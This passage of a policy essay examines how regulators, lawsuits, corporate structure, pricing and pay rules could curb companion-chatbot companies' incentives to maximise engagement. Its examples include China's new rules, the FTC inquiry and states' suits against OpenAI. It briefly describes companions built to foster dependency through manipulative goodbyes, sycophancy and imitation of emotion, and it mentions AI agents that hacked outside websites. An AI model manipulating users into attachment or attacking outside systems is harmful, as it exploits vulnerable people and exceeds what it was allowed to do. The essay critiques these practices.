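Large Chinese companies responded to the rules by closing the features that let people create or talk to their own AI characters. In *AI拟人化新规正式落地，智能体告别“野蛮生长”* (宋 and 温, 2026), the law professor Xue Jun attributes this mainly to the cost of compliance and uncertainty about what the rules cover. He also considers private one-to-one conversations especially hard to supervise. For a company that earns most of its money elsewhere, closing the feature was cheaper than checking every character its users had made.

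This was roughly Lange's last remedy, stopping the activity, and it hurt some users. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes Li Linlin, 24, who had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years. She cried for days after losing him and never got to say goodbye. When ByteDance closed its companion feature, it directed users to another of its apps, devoted entirely to AI characters, so it still stood to gain from their attachment.

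Lange argues that when a company makes such changes, it owes its users advance notice, an explanation, time to adjust and access to their past conversations. ByteDance announced on July 3 that it would close the feature in its Doubao assistant on July 15, and let users see their data until October 15. Users who are losing a two-year relationship need more than twelve days' warning, even if that would be enough for a change to a shopping feature.

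Cost is also a problem for small companies, because every provider has to submit an assessment when it launches and a large company can spread that expense over more users. A regulator could require every company to keep an automatic log of its tests, but require only larger ones to use outside reviewers. Exempting small companies completely would be risky because they might make the clingiest companions.

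Chinese regulators don't depend on companies for their income, but they answer to a government with its own aims. The same measures ban content that goes against "socialist core values". Song Wenxin, a designer interviewed in the ABC News story, voiced a common suspicion that the government wants women to have children instead of AI boyfriends. She offered no evidence, but a regulator with the power to close companions to protect relationships can also use it for other reasons.

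*New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (Chen, 2026) quotes a law school dean who predicts that the rules will turn companies away from "high user stickiness". It's too early to tell whether they will. Companies still need users to come back, and Latham & Watkins says the rules probably don't reach foreign providers.

### The FTC's questions and Europe's proposals

The US Federal Trade Commission can demand information from companies without accusing them of anything. In September 2025 it used this power on seven companies whose chatbots can act as companions, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI. It asked how they make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm before and after release.

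The question about money nearly covers Rosa's decision, but a company could truthfully answer that it sells subscriptions. To learn why the company chose version B, the FTC would have to ask for the test results, the target and the bonus plan. Even complete answers wouldn't stop a launch, because the FTC would need to bring a separate case to do that.

The FTC doesn't seem to have published any findings from this inquiry. In September 2026 it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers, according to the Associated Press story *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). It then subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Washenko's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* (2026). The Associated Press story discusses AI agents that hacked outside websites and doesn't mention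 companions, so this investigation may be separate from the inquiry.

European law so far mostly concerns what companies tell users. The EU AI Act's requirement that companies disclose that a chatbot isn't human was due to take effect on August 2, 2026, according to IAPP's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. In November 2025 the European Parliament went further and called for a ban on engagement-based recommendation systems for minors. The European Commission also asked about addictive design in its 2025 consultation on a planned Digital Fairness Act.

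The Parliament's resolution isn't binding, and legislators would have to adapt a rule about feeds of posts and videos to cover a chatbot's training. But the rule would restrict what a company optimizes. Under a similar rule for companions, Rosa's company could still count how many teenagers came back, as long as it didn't use the figure to train the model or choose its replies.

### Lawsuits as a change to the payoff

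Singer and Sheehan contrast China's administrative oversight with US states' reliance on liability. The threat of damages can lead Rosa to reject version B even if nobody outside the company ever sees her target. During a lawsuit, plaintiffs can demand internal documents, which gives them better access than most regulators have.

On October 14, 2026, eight states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of deception for calling its products safe when they were harmful. The states also allege that it collected children's data without proper consent. They cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement and build dependency. Florida had already sued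 in June over similar concerns.

These are allegations, and the cases have barely begun. The choice of legal theory will affect what the states can achieve. OpenAI could respond to a judgment about false safety claims by withdrawing the claims, without changing any retention target. The states could ask for more in a settlement, and they might learn what to ask for from the documents they obtain.

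Meta's settlement in August 2026 over teenagers' use of social media may have encouraged the states. Bernard and Hendrix call it a landmark and note that many of the new claims resemble those against Meta. They don't say that the settlement restricts Meta's metrics, experiments or pay, so it isn't yet a precedent for such restrictions.

Character.AI shows how liability can stop constraining a technology when the company behind it fails. The company settled a lawsuit by the mother of a Florida teenager who died by suicide after becoming attached to one of its characters. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) reports that the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Disney opened the bidding for a license to Character.AI's technology at $20 million and was hiring much of the company's staff. Neither this account nor Singer and Sheehan's mentions a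 settlement term that would follow the technology to a new owner or limit how that owner measures engagement.

A company with $20 million can't pay more than $20 million in damages, however many people it has harmed, and its executives usually keep the bonuses they already received. Liability is therefore weakest against a small company that grows quickly and owns little, which describes many makers of companion apps. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer would have its own reason to ask about version B before covering the company.

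Legal settlements can address a company's incentives. In 2016 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau fined Wells Fargo $100 million after employees under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts that customers had not requested. The settlement also required the bank to hire an independent consultant to review its sales practices, and the bank dropped product sales goals for its branch staff. A similar settlement could require Rosa's company to remove retention from its bonuses and let a consultant review its tests. The Wells Fargo case was easier for regulators, though, because customers could say whether they had asked for an account.

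### A duty of loyalty or a duty of care

The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed in 2016 that companies holding large amounts of personal data should be "information fiduciaries", with duties to their users like those of doctors and lawyers. He was partly trying to answer the objection that privacy laws restrict free speech. The law can punish a lawyer for using a client's secrets against the client, even when the lawyer does so by speaking, and Balkin argued that the law could treat online companies similarly.

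In 2019, David Pozen and Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, criticized the idea of making companies fiduciaries for their users. They argued that directors already owe duties to shareholders, and that a company that makes money from people's attention can't easily put users first without changing its business. They also doubted that anyone could enforce such duties against companies with millions of users, and feared that giving companies the flattering label "fiduciary" would replace stronger measures, such as breaking them up.

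Lange tries to avoid these problems by applying the duty only to assistants that people rely on over a long period, and by specifying changes to the company's structure. He also insists that his account shouldn't replace regulation or competition policy. This partly answers the last objection. It doesn't solve enforcement, because Lange describes what companies should do internally and leaves legal remedies to others. If Rosa ignored his advice, a user could sue her company only under a separate law.

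A duty of care is easier to enforce, since the test is whether a company took reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to impose one on chatbot companies to protect minors. The duty would cover design, development and operation, and companies would have to evaluate the risks to minors and publish the results. The group argues that companies can quietly abandon voluntary commitments, and that teenagers may move to chatbots with fewer safeguards.

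Under such a law, Rosa's company would have a strong reason to measure over-attachment among teenagers before it released version B. It could still set a retention target and pay her for meeting it. A duty of care that covers only minors also wouldn't protect the 8,000 adults or the widower who enjoys his companion. A duty of loyalty would go further and forbid the company to choose a goodbye for its own benefit at users' expense, even if nobody could prove an injury, but a court would then have to decide why the company chose it.

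Companies may challenge the reporting requirement on free-speech grounds. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required online companies to assess and report on the risk of exposing children to harmful content, because that part probably violated the First Amendment. A law that made Rosa's company give a regulator its existing test results would be easier to defend than one that made it publish an opinion about whether its characters are harmful. Rules about bonuses should raise even fewer speech problems, since they don't restrict what a companion can say.

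### Ownership, prices and pay

A company could also become a public benefit corporation. In Delaware, directors of such a corporation must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects. This would protect the directors of Rosa's company if they rejected version B and a shareholder complained, but it wouldn't oblige them to reject it. Users can't sue to enforce the balance, because Delaware allows only shareholders with a large enough stake to do so.

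OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, and three months later the company told its expert council that it would go ahead with adult mode. Flourish, the app with no manipulative farewells, is also a public benefit corporation, but it differs from its rivals in too many other ways to show that its legal form is the reason it has none.

Pricing affects the incentive more directly. Suppose an hour of chat costs 2 cents in computing and brings in 15 cents from advertising. If a user goes from one hour a day to two, the company earns another $3.90 a month. With a flat subscription and no advertising, that added hour costs the company 60 cents a month. A ban on advertising in companion apps would therefore give companies a reason to prefer shorter conversations.

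The company would still need users to renew. Like a gym, it would earn most from people who pay every month but rarely use the service, and the companion could discourage them from cancelling. A law could end each subscription unless the user chose to renew it, which would help people who had forgotten they were paying. But this would also make the day before renewal the most profitable time for the companion to plead with the user to stay, so the law would need a rule for the companion's behavior that day.

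A health service or charity could pay the company a fixed fee for each person who needs a companion, however much they use it. This comes closest to eliminating the conflict of interest. But at renewal, the funder would want to know whether the companion was worth the money, and the easiest evidence to produce would be how many people used it. If the funder asked instead about users' loneliness, sleep and contact with friends, the company would have a reason to improve those.

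Rosa's bonus is probably the easiest thing to change. The company could drop retention from its criteria, or withhold payment if over-attachment rises by more than 0.1 percentage points. Version B raises over-attachment by 0.4 points, so under the second rule Rosa would lose her $50,000 if she released that version. This would give her a reason to prefer a questionnaire that finds few cases, so someone else would have to choose and run it. The company could also delay the bonus for a year, since over-attachment may take months to appear.

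US rules already regulate pay in this way by forbidding lenders from paying mortgage brokers more for arranging a loan with a higher interest rate. A similar rule for companion companies would miss the founders and employees who own shares, because their wealth grows with the number of users even without a bonus. It would affect managers like Rosa more, who make many of the small decisions about goodbyes and notifications.

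### Models that people run themselves

Some people download a model and run a companion on their own computers. No company then tests new goodbye messages on them or earns more when they return. Outsiders using most of the instruments above would have nobody to inspect, and China's app-store checks wouldn't apply to a file downloaded directly.

These users can still become over-attached. Before releasing the model, the developer may have trained it to keep people talking, and that tendency could remain after the developer no longer has a commercial interest in it. Outsiders could test a popular model when it comes out and publish the results, but they couldn't recall copies people had already downloaded.

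A business that puts a downloaded model into a paid app is different, because it has subscribers and can set retention targets. A regulator could hold that business responsible for the farewell messages it tests and the bonuses it pays, even if it had no part in training the model.
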